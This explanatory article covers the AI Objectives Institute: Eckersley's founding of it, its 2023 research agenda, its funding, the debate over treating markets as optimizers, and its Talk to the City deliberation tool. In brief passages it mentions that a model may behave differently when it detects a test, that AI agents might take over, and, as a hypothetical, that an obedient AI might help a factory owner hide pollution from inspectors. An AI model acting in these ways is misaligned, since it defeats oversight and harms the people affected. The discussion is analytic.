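# The AI Objectives Institute's 2023 whitepaper on aligning markets, institutions and AI

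## The AI Objectives Institute and its whitepaper

The AI Objectives Institute is a non-profit research lab that works on how AI systems, markets and bureaucracies can serve the people who live with them. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known mainly for his work on internet privacy and security, co-founded it. In February 2023, five months after his death, the institute published a whitepaper titled *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. A recurring idea in the institute's work is that markets and bureaucracies, much like trained AI models, optimize for some measure, and people get hurt when that measure leaves out something they care about.

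A whitepaper is a position document that an organization publishes itself, without the peer review a journal article goes through. The AI Objectives Institute has kept this one as the reference statement of its approach, and its home page still directed readers to it in March 2026. In a 2023 research post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute cited the whitepaper for the idea that people will use AI to change how they organize themselves, so solutions to problems in technical systems may carry over to social ones, and vice versa. The institute also used the post to explain its avenues of research, its strategy and why it expected the work to matter.

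### From internet security to AI

According to his homepage, *About Peter Eckersley*, Eckersley held a doctorate in computer science and law from the University of Melbourne and spent many years as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He helped create Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypting their traffic, and browser tools such as HTTPS Everywhere and Privacy Badger. He then became the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society groups together.

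His AI work began with concrete harms. The Markup, a news outlet, recalled a report in which he set ten minimum requirements for software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and asked whether anyone should use such tools at all. He also worked on SafeLife, an environment for testing the safety of systems that learn by trial and error, and studied whether powerful optimizing systems should be uncertain about their own ethical objectives. That last question is close to the institute's own, since the more forcefully a system pursues a fixed goal, the more damage it does if the goal is slightly wrong.

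On the same homepage, he described the institute as a new non-profit for work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". The phrase drew suspicion, and in reply to a critic online, Eckersley denied that the group had a political programme and said it wanted input from people of differing politics. He conceded that its first public statements had focused too much on market failures, and wrote that the goal was to reduce the rates of both market and regulatory failures.

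Eckersley died in September 2022. Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, took over the leadership, according to *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a notice from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Brittney Gallagher also took a leading role. The institute held a soft launch in March 2023. In Wired, Greenberg's *A privacy hero's final wish* (2023) described it as an attempt to steer AI toward "human flourishing". According to IAPP's summary of that article, the institute aimed to redirect AI's objectives rather than hold back its progress, and the destructive forces to steer away from included the climate crisis, income inequality and "rampant nationalism".

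The institute received funding well before it published an agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $485,000 in general support for the institute, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the donor and the Foresight Institute as the receiving charity. The fund advises donors on where to give. In that round, six recommenders each estimated the value of an extra dollar to each applicant, and the donors decided how much to trust each recommender. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, so the award is good evidence that at least one recommender was enthusiastic but weak evidence of what the field as a whole thought.

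The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants shows further recommendations of $492,000 in the first half of 2023, $538,000 in 2024 and $312,000 in 2026. The first of these went through another charity, the Goodly Institute, and the later ones went to the institute directly, which fits the 2024 date that a donation page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, gives for its non-profit status. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) lists a recommended $500,000 for two projects, the opinion-summarizing tool Talk to the City and the journaling prototype Moral Mirror. In total, these two funders recommended about $2.3 million in grants, which gave the agenda the budget of a small laboratory. The round that produced the $492,000 recommendation also produced one of $3.2 million for a single team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

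### The terms

An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes towards high values of some measure, called its objective function, whether or not anyone chose that measure. For an AI model in training, the objective function is the reward or score that the training process pushes up, and for a firm it is roughly profit.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Suppose a factory that makes *q* units earns a profit of 10*q* − *q*², and each unit does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. An owner who considers only profit makes 5 units, which yields a profit of 25 and damage of 20, so the owner and neighbours together are 5 better off. At 3 units, profit would be 21 and damage 12, leaving them 9 better off. The owner has optimized correctly, but for an objective that leaves out the damage to the neighbours. Eckersley described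 some bad market outcomes as missing components of the objective function that markets optimize.

The textbook fix is a tax of 4 per unit, which makes 3 units the owner's best choice too. Fixes of this kind go wrong because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for changing it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If inspectors cannot observe the damage and instead tax the smoke from the main chimney, the owner has a reason to build a second chimney. Eckersley thought that taxes, subsidies, regulations, corporate social targets and product labels all run a significant risk of failing like this, and that such failures closely resemble failures of AI safety. The institute and its critics disagree about how far that comparison holds.

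Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the people it affects want or need. Much writing on AI uses the word more narrowly. *Aligned with whom?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, distinguishes direct alignment, where a system accomplishes the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups or on society. Software that maximized the factory's profit would be directly aligned but socially misaligned. The institute is mostly concerned with social alignment. Writing on its behalf in *The problem with the word alignment*, Grietzer (2024) argued that the vocabulary of "AI alignment" creates bias and confusion, and instead described the institute's purpose as directing the impact of AI towards human autonomy and flourishing.

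### Three avenues of research

The AI Objectives Institute compared humanity's position to an escape room to explain its three avenues of research. The players have limited time to solve the puzzles, and they must keep talking to one another and think clearly in a strange and overstimulating place. Problem-solving, cooperation and autonomy correspond roughly to the three avenues, which have had two sets of names.

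| Name in an outside directory | Name in the institute's 2023 post | Work the institute placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of markets, AI and other optimizers | Sociotechnical alignment | Ways of developing AI that keep both AI systems and institutions governable |
| Scaling cooperation with AI assistance | Scalable coordination | Making deliberation and cooperation work among more people, with demonstrations of useful applications |
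| Human attention and epistemic security | Human autonomy | Preserving and improving people's agency, with experiments that use existing AI to make them more resilient |

The cooperation avenue is the same under either name, but the other two differ in substance. "Alignment of markets, AI and other optimizers" states the thesis that these are all things of one kind and that one body of theory might cover them. "Sociotechnical alignment" requires fewer assumptions, because a researcher can want AI systems and the institutions around them to be governable together without believing that a market has an objective function. The label also omits markets, as does the institute's one-line description of the avenue, which refers to institutions.

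The autonomy avenue became broader. Epistemic security means protecting people's ability to tell what is true, and advertisers and feeds compete for attention, so the directory's wording describes a defence against manipulation. Autonomy covers that and also people's capacity to work out what they want and act on it. A journaling tool fits under autonomy much more easily than under security. But the broader goal is less precise. One could at least imagine testing whether a tool helps readers spot a fabricated article, while there is no obvious way to measure what the institute calls "civilizational health and agency".

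This isn't enough to show a change of mind, since the directory entry has no date and both sets of names may have been in use at once. But the institute's descriptions of itself do change in tone. Eckersley wrote of transformations of capitalism. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Objectives Institute* gives a later description, in which AI and future economic systems have "genuine human objectives at their core, enabled by broad public input and scalable cooperation". The institute used the same words when it introduced *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, a plan for AI-assisted decision-making in institutions. By March 2026 it had added "free markets" to that sentence, bringing markets back as part of the means, and described its work as decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI's future.

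### Differential technological development

The avenues are connected by a strategy called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. The institute took its definition from a 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, who proposed the principle for risky technologies in general. Under this principle, the order in which technologies arrive matters. For example, a society is better off if it has good tools for detecting machine-written text before such text floods its news than if the tools arrive afterward.

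The AI Objectives Institute sorted the work it had in mind into three categories:

- Paradigms for safer, more governable systems. These include results from interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model, and the Open Agency Architecture, a design that builds decision-making from bounded, checked components with human oversight where they connect.
- Support for civilizational resilience, or "raising the sanity waterline". This means technology that helps people notice threats, defend themselves and decide well at critical moments, such as tools that identify machine-generated content or help people clarify what they want.
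- Prefiguration of good outcomes after transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. Here the institute wanted small experiments, run now, in fitting new capabilities into social life in ways that people can still correct.

The institute argued that the strategy is usable even when nobody knows how AI will develop, because it does not require perfect prediction of a technology's effects, applies at every stage of development (though acting early does more), and allows progress without directly opposing existing incentives.

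The claim about prediction is true but incomplete, and the institute promised only "some degree of efficacy". The strategy still requires someone to predict which technologies will be protective, and developing a technology faster does not help if it is unclear whether its effect will be good or bad. For example, a program that summarizes the opinions of ten thousand citizens for a city council could also help a government identify its opponents.

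The claim about incentives is hard to reconcile with the institute's diagnosis. If markets neglect whatever is missing from their objective function, they will presumably neglect protective tools that nobody pays for. Someone then has to fund those tools despite market incentives, as the grants above did. The institute presented the strategy as a complement to changing the incentives themselves.

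The institute also planned a paper that would treat the ordering problem more rigorously by modeling development as an iterated game. In each round, a civilization uses some of its capabilities, and each use either depletes or enhances its autonomy in later rounds, which affects how responsibly it can use later capabilities. Losses in such a game can compound. For example, a technology that leaves people slightly worse at judging the next one does harm beyond its immediate effects. The institute hoped to derive from the model which properties of the world are worth protecting above others. Its example was justified confidence that information from machines is usually true, since people who have that confidence can keep telling true information from false. At the time of the 2023 post, the institute did not yet have a rule for ranking one project above another.

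The institute said it would apply existing models and do no research on scaling up their capabilities. This keeps it from adding to the race it worries about, and the institute argued that groups outside the race are freer to explore designs that competing laboratories can no longer pursue. It also planned no technical alignment or interpretability research apart from work on integrating social and technical systems, although it called progress in those fields essential. These decisions leave the institute dependent on others, and its tools can be only as reliable as the language models that other companies build. It acknowledged that the models of 2023 were not reliable or intelligible enough for some uses, so it chose to begin with small, bounded experiments.

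### The theory of impact

The AI Objectives Institute gave four connected reasons for expecting all this to do good, and they are not equally well supported.

The argument from governance begins with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In standard economic terms, reducing this risk is a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, so failing to reduce it is a coordination failure. The institute expects better public deliberation and global coordination to reduce the risk. The argument depends on this step, but the institute assumed it and did not explain how better deliberation would come to bind anyone. A citizens' panel can reach an excellent understanding of AI policy while the companies and governments that build the systems carry on as before.

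The argument from benefits is that AI could do enormous good, but that solving technical alignment is not enough to achieve it. The second claim seems right, because even with a perfectly obedient system, someone must decide who commands it and for what. The institute did not address whether inquiry into good futures should now take priority over work on keeping systems obedient.

In its argument from neglected engineering, the institute claimed that better governance will need new ways of building AI, that mainstream large-scale research will not pursue them, and that a small independent laboratory is therefore well placed to do so and to influence the field. This argument relies on forecasts of other people's behaviour and of the institute's own influence. As something that could count as evidence, the institute intended to show that a modular system of the Open Agency kind could match,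 or even beat, single large models in bounded learning environments. In 2023 that was a goal for a prototype, and success in bounded environments would not by itself show that the approach works outside them or that a leading laboratory would adopt it.

The argument from continuity is that socially useful work today will shape the AI of later decades. The institute called this a belief and acknowledged that the relation between immediate benefits and long-term alignment "can be complex and unexpected". If the relation is unpredictable, then even if a tool helps a union or a refugee camp this year, its long-term value needs separate evidence.

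## The argument that markets and institutions are optimizers

The argument for treating economic institutions and AI systems as one problem has five steps. It is reconstructed here from Eckersley's forum comments, the institute's descriptions of itself and work by other writers with similar views, none of which numbers the steps or puts them in this order.

1. Markets, firms and bureaucracies systematically select for certain measures, such as profit, market share or the number of cases closed.
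2. Those measures leave out things that people value.
3. The resulting failures resemble those of an AI system trained on a badly specified objective, so remedies for one may work for the other.
4. An AI system that obeys such an institution makes it better at pursuing its measure, whatever the measure leaves out.
5. Alignment work therefore has to cover institutions as well as AI systems.

Most of the objections below come from online discussions in 2021, more than a year before the whitepaper. They were responses to the institute's website, its kick-off call and Eckersley's comments.

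### A dye works and a levy

Suppose a dye works can use a clean process that earns 8 and harms nobody, or a dirty one that earns 10 but does 5 in damage to people downstream. An owner who looks only at profit picks the dirty process. The total gain to the owner and the people downstream is then 5, when it could have been 8.

| Situation | Profit if clean | Profit if dirty | Owner's choice | Total for everyone |
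|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 8 | 10 | Dirty | 5 |
| Levy of 5 on measured harm | 8 | 5 | Clean | 8 |
| Same levy, but 1 spent on concealment hides all the harm | 8 | 9 | Dirty | 4 |

The levy adds the missing incentive, and it works as long as inspectors can measure the harm. If the owner can hide all the harm by spending 1, the owner will choose the dirty process again. The total is then 1 lower than with no levy, because the damage is the same and the owner has wasted 1 on hiding it. This is the kind of Goodhart failure that worried Eckersley.

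An owner who conceals the harm perfectly pays nothing however large the levy is, so raising it doesn't help without inspections. If inspectors uncover the hidden harm with probability *p* and then charge the levy, the dirty process earns 9 − 5*p* on average, which is less than 8 once *p* is above one fifth. Raising the levy to 10 lowers that threshold to one tenth. Inspections are worth paying for as long as they cost less than 3, the difference between a total of 8 and a total of 5.

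Eckersley thought that people on the left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they start from different estimates of how often markets and interventions fail. The dye works shows how this could happen. Let *q* be the chance that the owner can hide the harm for 1. The average total is then 8 − 4*q* with the levy and 5 without it, so the levy is worth having if *q* is below 0.75. Someone who puts *q* at 0.5 will support the levy and someone who puts it at 0.9 will oppose it, even if they care equally about the river.

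He said that dismantling markets absolutely did not follow from his view. He wanted an "algorithmic approach" to deciding whether and how to add missing incentives, and presumably had calculations of this kind in mind. They are difficult in practice because the regulator isn't given a value for *q*.

### Do markets and firms have objectives?

One commenter in 2021 rejected the first step, arguing that a market has no source code and so no place where anyone could set or change its objective function. In the commenter's view, a market is just a group of people making voluntary trades in their own interests. Bad outcomes arise from strategic interaction, in which each person acts sensibly given what the others do, but the result is not Pareto efficient, meaning that another outcome would make some of them better off and nobody worse off. Eckersley posted no reply.

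The argument requires only that outcomes move predictably towards high values of some measure, which can happen even though, as the commenter rightly says, nobody wrote a goal into the market. Some strategic interactions work this way. For example, suppose two crews fishing the same lake each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each crew earns 1 more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and they earn 2 in total instead of 6. An observer could predict this by assuming that the lake maximizes the number of crews that overfish, a measure neither crew cares about.

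In what game theorists call a potential game, a single measure rises whenever a player changes strategy to improve their own payoff. Many games have no such measure. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if each player keeps choosing the best reply to the other's last move, play cycles and nothing rises steadily. So "markets are optimizers" may be true of one market and false of another, and anyone relying on the claim has to check whether it holds for the market in question.

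The two descriptions also point to different remedies. A charge of 2 for overfishing would solve the lake's problem, and this fits Eckersley's picture of a missing incentive. An enforceable agreement between the crews would solve it too, but someone looking for the missing term in an objective function could easily overlook that option.

Firms fit the first step better than markets do. *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The essay calls profit a corporation's "built-in operating system". It argues that activist shareholders and quarterly earnings expectations press executives for short-term returns, and that executives who resist risk losing their jobs, or the whole company, to a hostile takeover.

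Real firms are still messier than a program that maximizes one number. Departments fight each other, managers protect their own pay and status, and a new chief executive may reverse the last one's strategy. Investors can push a firm towards profit even if nobody inside it puts profit first, which partly answers this objection. But that pressure is weaker where a founder or a foundation controls the shares, and investors can't bid to take over a government department. The AI Objectives Institute counts bureaucracies, along with AI and markets, among the "large-scale systems" it wants to use for humanity's benefit, so the argument is incomplete without a separate account of what bureaucracies select for and what keeps them selecting for it.

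The second step, that these measures omit things people value, is much less controversial, and economists have written about it for a century. The commenter who rejected the first step pointed to the large literature on market and regulatory failures and asked how the institute's approach compared with it. The question is fair, because the dye works example is all textbook economics. The comparison with AI adds something only if ideas from one field help in the other.

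### Do remedies carry over?

When Eckersley introduced the institute in 2021, he proposed that researchers look for problems predicted for AI that already exist in capitalism, use the tools of AI safety to improve capitalism, and use the lessons of capitalism to build safer AI.

Another commenter that year was sceptical of the last of these, arguing that anyone reforming capitalism must treat people as black boxes, because nobody can know exactly what an individual will do. AI researchers can study a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and hope to work out what algorithm they implement. They can also test copies of a model to check, for example, whether it uses a concept consistently, whereas a person would remember the previous test. An alignment researcher who used only an economic regulator's methods would give up these advantages without gaining anything in return.

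A regulator cannot test the owner of the dye works under a thousand slightly different inspection regimes to find the ones that lead to concealment, but a developer can do something like this with a model before anyone uses it. This advantage is limited because researchers can so far only partly interpret the weights of large models, and a capable model may behave differently if it detects a test.

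The objection shows only that lessons from institutions shouldn't set the limits of alignment research, and some of those lessons still apply to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives an example. No contract can cover every contingency, but people manage because courts and shared norms fill the gaps. An AI system's reward function can't cover every contingency either, so a designer might do better to give the system some way of learning and respecting those norms than to keep adding terms to the reward.

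The sceptical commenter found the reverse direction, from AI alignment to capitalism, more plausible, but admitted to knowing much less about it. The asymmetry counts against this direction too, because some of the best tools in AI safety depend on opening up or copying the system, so a regulator cannot borrow them. Advice about objectives can carry over, such as expecting people to game a measure and testing it in a small trial first, but good regulators already know most of it.

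### Obedient AI in a flawed institution

*The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, bluntly states the fourth step, that corporations create, own and manage AI systems, which "will inherit their objectives". The article notes that environmental, social and governance targets have had limited effect on companies because they remain an afterthought while the main objective stays in place. It also compares how corporations resist oversight to how people fear a superintelligent AI would. Purdue Pharma, for instance, successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors who prescribed the opioid OxyContin, and marketed the drug as non-addictive.

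Suppose concealment at the dye works had cost 3 instead of 1. The dirty process would then earn 7 and the clean one would still earn 8, so the levy would work. Now the owner asks an AI system to raise profits, and it finds a way to hide the harm for 1. The levy stops working, although the owner's character, the law and the river haven't changed. The system did what the owner wanted. But an inspector with a similar system might find hidden harm more cheaply. Obedient AI strengthens whichever side uses it better, so the outcome depends partly on whether inspectors get good tools before owners do.

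The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit argue in *Aligned with whom?* that direct and social alignment need different solutions. Work on direct alignment is mostly about implementing goals more robustly. Social alignment problems typically arise from a conflict between individual and group goals, which better implementation cannot resolve. Making the dye works' system more reliable, for example, only makes it better at concealment.

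Korinek and Balwit propose enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, and designing new norms that apply directly to AI systems. At the dye works, a court could hold the owner liable for the concealment, or the developer could build a system that refuses to help with it. Such a refusal would protect the river even if the owner still cared only about profit. "Inherit" is therefore too strong, since a system can serve a company without sharing all of its aims.

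Korinek and Balwit want AI systems to be socially aligned, and consider how laws, social norms, markets and the design of the technology could each contribute. They treat institutions mainly as a means to that end, whereas the institute thinks institutions also need aligning. The two positions are closer in practice than they look, because a company that profits from concealment will not buy a system that refuses to conceal things unless a law or a shortage of alternatives forces it to, and someone has to get that law passed and enforced.

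### Whose goals?

If alignment has to cover institutions, someone must decide what the institutions should aim for. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a recommender in the grant round that funded the institute, considered its work harmful for this reason. In 2021 he wrote that the institute's principle was to bring AI under "democratic control" and then use it to enforce a political agenda.

Mowshowitz opposed the particular agenda he saw, and he also thought nobody should be doing this with any agenda, because it turns AI into a prize for political factions to fight over. When Eckersley denied having an agenda, Mowshowitz replied that in that case the institute's communications were highly misleading, and that he probably had other disagreements with it too. Another participant thought the language was part of the problem. People who hear capitalism called "suboptimal" may suspect the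 speaker has a specific replacement in mind, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* had made a similar point in the vocabulary of academic economics without raising that suspicion.

The denial, if believed, resolves the complaint about a particular agenda but not the more general one. Eckersley distinguished between which goals society should pursue, on which the institute tried to take no strong position, and how society should choose its economic goals, on which he said it might take positions, carefully. But rules for choosing goals are political too. A rule that gives the people downstream a vote on the dye works will produce a different result from one that leaves the decision to its owner and customers. The institute could be sincere about its neutrality on goals and still be the sort of project that Mowshowitz objected to.

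### Six problems with one name

By 2024 the institute had doubts about the word "alignment" itself. In the essay it published that February, Grietzer separated six problems that people in the field call "the alignment problem":

- preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own
- making the way AI systems process information intelligible to people
- getting AI systems to solve problems as their users or designers specify them
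- making sure that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it
- getting advanced AI agents to learn what humans value, in the form of a utility function
- steering the effects of AI on society as a whole towards good long-term outcomes

These aren't interchangeable, and anyone who treats one as central is relying on a theory about how it relates to the others. For example, someone may think that an agent that had learned human values would have no reason to seize power and would also bring about good outcomes for society, so solving one problem would solve all three. Using a single word for all of them hides assumptions like this and causes disputes. Many machine learning researchers count any progress in getting models to do tasks reliably as alignment work, while people who worry about takeover may see the same progress as a dangerous gain in capability.

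Korinek and Balwit's two categories cover most of this list, but erosion of agency doesn't fit either one neatly. A person who hands every decision to an assistant may lose the ability to decide well. This isn't a failure of direct alignment, because the assistant does exactly what it is asked, and it isn't an externality, because nobody else is harmed.

The essay is also a problem for the five-step argument, which depends on "alignment" meaning much the same thing for a company and for a model. The conclusion that alignment must cover institutions is plausible if the aim is good outcomes for society or the protection of human agency. It is much less plausible if the aim is intelligibility, because reforming a company's incentives may lead it to fund more research but won't explain what a network is computing. The case for working on institutions is stronger when it is limited to social outcomes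 and human agency than when it claims to cover everything called alignment.

### The argument since 2025

Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues later made a similar argument in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argued that a system perfectly aligned with the organization that runs it can still cause harm if the organization's goals conflict with those of other institutions and people. They concluded that AI systems and institutions need to be aligned at the same time, which is close to the fifth step. They also argued that the measures go wrong because preference rankings and utility functions carry too little information about values, and proposed richer, "thick" models that can distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference. In the dye works example, a customer's choice of the cheaper cloth would not count as evidence that the customer doesn't care about the river.

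Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Deger Turan, who had led the institute after Eckersley's death, was a co-author. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, people lose this leverage even if no system rebels. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, as when companies use economic power to change the law.

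This version assumes only that institutions treat people worse when they no longer depend on them. It doesn't require a market to have an objective, so it avoids the objection about source code. It also explains why AI might make an old problem much worse, which the analogy between markets and AI does not do on its own. The evidence for it is largely historical and indirect, since no society has yet run without human labour.

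A 2026 paper on structural value alignment is more cautious. It examines which structural conditions give rise to alignment problems across social and technical settings, rather than proposing new training methods. It also warns that better distinctions alone don't solve anything. For instance, calling part of the problem "normative" acknowledges that values matter but provides no way to decide which values should guide an AI system, or why. The same could be said of the distinction between direct and social alignment, and of the institute's list of six problems.

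The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are more optimistic about existing institutions, and in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) they defended markets and democracy as self-correcting. If this is right, the five-step argument gives too much weight to how institutions perform at one moment. A market may fail to protect the river this year, but the people downstream can complain and vote for a levy, then discover the concealment and vote for inspectors. The outcome depends on whether such corrections come faster than the damage, and a project to realign institutions could do harm if it interfered with them.

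The disagreement between this view and gradual disempowerment is about whether the corrections would keep working once people were no longer needed. Votes and purchases have force because someone has a reason to respond to them. People with no income can't hurt a company by boycotting it, and a government that no longer relies on people's taxes or work has less reason to respect the result of an election. Past self-correction happened while institutions depended on people, so it is better evidence about a world where that dependence continues than about one where it ends.

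A 2025 review of AI safety research listed the institute in two categories. The first, *Aligning what?*, covers alternatives to the usual focus on a single AI agent. It describes cultures as partly like agents and markets as "intelligence-like", a softer form of the institute's original thesis. The second, *Aligned to who?*, covers attempts to shape the social and technical feedback around AI throughout its development, on the view that adding principles after a model's main training is not enough. The review estimated that all the groups in the first category together had the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time workers, and all those in the second had 5 to 15.

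## Talk to the City and AI-assisted deliberation

Aligning an institution with the people it affects requires finding out what they want, and the usual methods each miss some of this information. Votes record people's choices but not their reasons. Large opinion polls ask narrow questions, often in leading terms, while focus groups gather detailed views from only a few people. In *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, Turan and McKenzie (2024) attributed this trade-off between scale and detail to the limited amount of free text that human analysts can read. Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's main project on scalable coordination, uses a language model to do most of the reading.

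Polis, an earlier program, had solved part of the problem. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and an algorithm finds groups of people who vote alike. But someone still has to work out what the groups believe and write it up. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), this took dozens of hours of skilled work per conversation.

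### From replies to a report

The process starts when someone who represents a group asks its members an open question. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card*, updated in May 2024, gives an example for a labour union: "What should be our top priorities for improving workplace conditions?" Suppose four members reply:

- Ana: "We get our shifts two days ahead, so I can't book childcare. I'd take a month's notice over a raise."
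- Ben: "Pay. My rent went up and my wages didn't."
- Carla: "Fix the heating in the loading bay, and tell us our shifts earlier."
- Dev: "Leave the rota alone. Late changes are how I pick up extra work."

If a survey had offered the options "pay", "hours" and "safety", Ana and Dev would both have ticked "hours", although they want opposite things.

The union official uploads the replies as a spreadsheet and can edit the prompts, which are the model's written instructions. In the version that Turan and McKenzie described, the software then worked in four stages:

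1. The model read all the replies and drafted a list of topics and subtopics.
2. It went through each reply again, extracted the claims in it, and filed each claim under a subtopic with the words it came from.
3. It compared the claims within each subtopic and merged those that meant the same thing.
4. The software sorted the topics by number of claims and produced a web page with charts.

The union's report might contain the following, with a link from each claim to the members' own words.

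| Topic | Subtopic | Claim | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Notice | The employer should announce shifts earlier | Ana, Carla |
| Scheduling | Extra work | Late changes let people pick up shifts | Dev |
| Pay | Cost of living | Wages should keep up with rent | Ben |
| Workplace | Heating | The employer should repair the loading bay's heating | Carla |

The tool can also suggest cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on. Here the crux may be whether longer notice would mean people get less extra work. The official could ask Dev whether he would accept a month's notice if the employer advertised spare shifts separately. Members can read the report too, and see how their views compare with their colleagues'.

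The names in the last column show who mentioned each claim, and shouldn't be read as votes. Ben didn't mention the rota, but he might well have supported earlier notice if someone had asked him. Ana's willingness to give up a raise would matter a lot in negotiations, but it appears in the table only if the model extracts it as a separate claim.

The institute recommends the tool to leaders who don't want to impose their own framing through narrow questions. An open question helps, but the official can still impose a framing through the prompts by suggesting themes, limiting the number of topics and choosing how aggressively the software merges claims. An official who found the rota complaints inconvenient could hide them under a broad topic such as "general conditions".

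### From simulated conversation to quotation

According to nihia and nishio's *Talk to the City*, the 2023 design clustered similar opinions mathematically and displayed them on a map. Users could open a cluster and, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), talk with it. The software gave a language model everything in the cluster as context, and the model replied as though it were the group.

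Deger Turan demonstrated this feature at Taiwan's digital ministry. In the ministry's transcript, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, he asked whether the AI would represent the community accurately, and answered "Not necessarily. Probably not." He thought it was still useful for research, such as looking for cruxes between two clusters.

In the union example, the official could ask the simulated scheduling group whether it would strike over the rota. The model would answer, even though no member had mentioned a strike. Later versions avoid this by tying each claim to a quotation, so readers can check what the person said.

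This also exposes subtler mistakes. One version of a report on Taiwanese workshops included a model-generated claim that technology might reduce how often caregivers visit hospitals. One of the quotations behind the claim was about patients' visits, and another was about the people who accompany them. Turan and McKenzie found no invented claims in their most detailed review, and concluded that users should worry more about such conflation than about invention.

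Quotations let readers check the claims in a report but don't show what it left out. In a trial with the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, the quotations were also often too short to convey people's reasons for their views on technical proposals.

Other tools have since linked summaries to their sources. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, which retrieves ten comments from city council meetings on an issue, summarizes them with citations, and plays the video from the moment each person spoke. A reader can easily check whether the summary neglects any of the ten comments, but has to trust that the software retrieved the right ones.

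### The Michigan evaluation

The institute's most detailed accuracy check comes from Heal Michigan, a 2023 project with Silent Cry, a non-profit that serves formerly incarcerated people. Twelve people, ten of them formerly incarcerated, gave about eight hours of video interviews about their community's problems and how to solve them. GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from the interviews, and the participants reviewed them.

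They flagged 26 claims, or 4.91% of the total. Seven were inaccurate summaries, four were under the wrong topic, and the other 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. The team corrected the first 11 and deleted the other 15, which made up 2.84% of the total. Turan and McKenzie call this figure the "revised error rate", although the deleted claims aren't in the final report and duplicates don't misrepresent anyone. Inaccurate summaries alone made up 1.3% of all claims.

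The flags were also unevenly spread. Six participants flagged nothing, while one flagged 5 of 37 claims, or 13.5%. The model may have handled some interviews worse than others, or some people may have checked more strictly. With twelve reviewers it is hard to tell, so 5% is only a rough guide to how the tool would perform elsewhere. In May 2024, the institute estimated that up to 10% of the opinions in its reports were redundant or in the wrong category.

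All these figures measure how many of the model's claims were wrong, not how many views it missed. One participant described leaving prison, doing everything right and still finding no housing. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street, and repaired it over several years until the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left her story out of the quotations supporting better access to housing, and the error rate does not count that omission.

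To measure omissions, someone could read a sample of the interviews without seeing the report, list the main points and count how many the model had found. In Michigan, the interviewer judged the topics and subtopics sensible, which is an informed opinion but comes from one person who was involved in the project.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a larger test, in which researchers collected 3,000 free-form opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarize them. They also trained a smaller model to evaluate the summaries from individual contributors' perspectives. This method can penalize a summary for leaving someone out, which checking the extracted claims cannot do.

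The institute reported in 2024 that processing about 100 paragraph-long replies usually cost less than $10. At that rate, 10,000 replies would cost under $1,000. These figures are based on GPT-4's prices at the time and cover only the use of the model, not the work of collecting the replies, adjusting the prompts and checking the results.

Other faults from that period included unexplained jargon, such as "prison gerrymandering", and wording that a community would reject, such as "convict" in the Michigan report. Less technical users found it intimidating to upload a spreadsheet and edit a prompt. By September 2025 the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* code page pointed visitors to a hosted version, though users were still expected to provide a spreadsheet file with set columns.

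### Uses and their effects

One Heal Michigan participant said he felt recognized when he watched his own interview, and viewers from outside the community said the clips helped them understand it. Silent Cry's director described the report as "where advocacy meets legislation", but Turan and McKenzie don't connect it to any change in the law.

In 2023 the Taiwan AI Academy led five workshops on AI with more than 400 participants, and the organizers used Talk to the City to help summarize over 2,000 opinions. The resulting report covered the workshops' official themes as well as concerns that ran across them, including AI's effects on society and culture. In interviews, people who had used other deliberation tools said Talk to the City conveyed context and nuance better. Turan and McKenzie concluded that it had ensured "a broader spectrum of voices was heard". The interviews support only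 the weaker conclusion that readers found the report useful, and Turan and McKenzie identify no policy that changed because of it.

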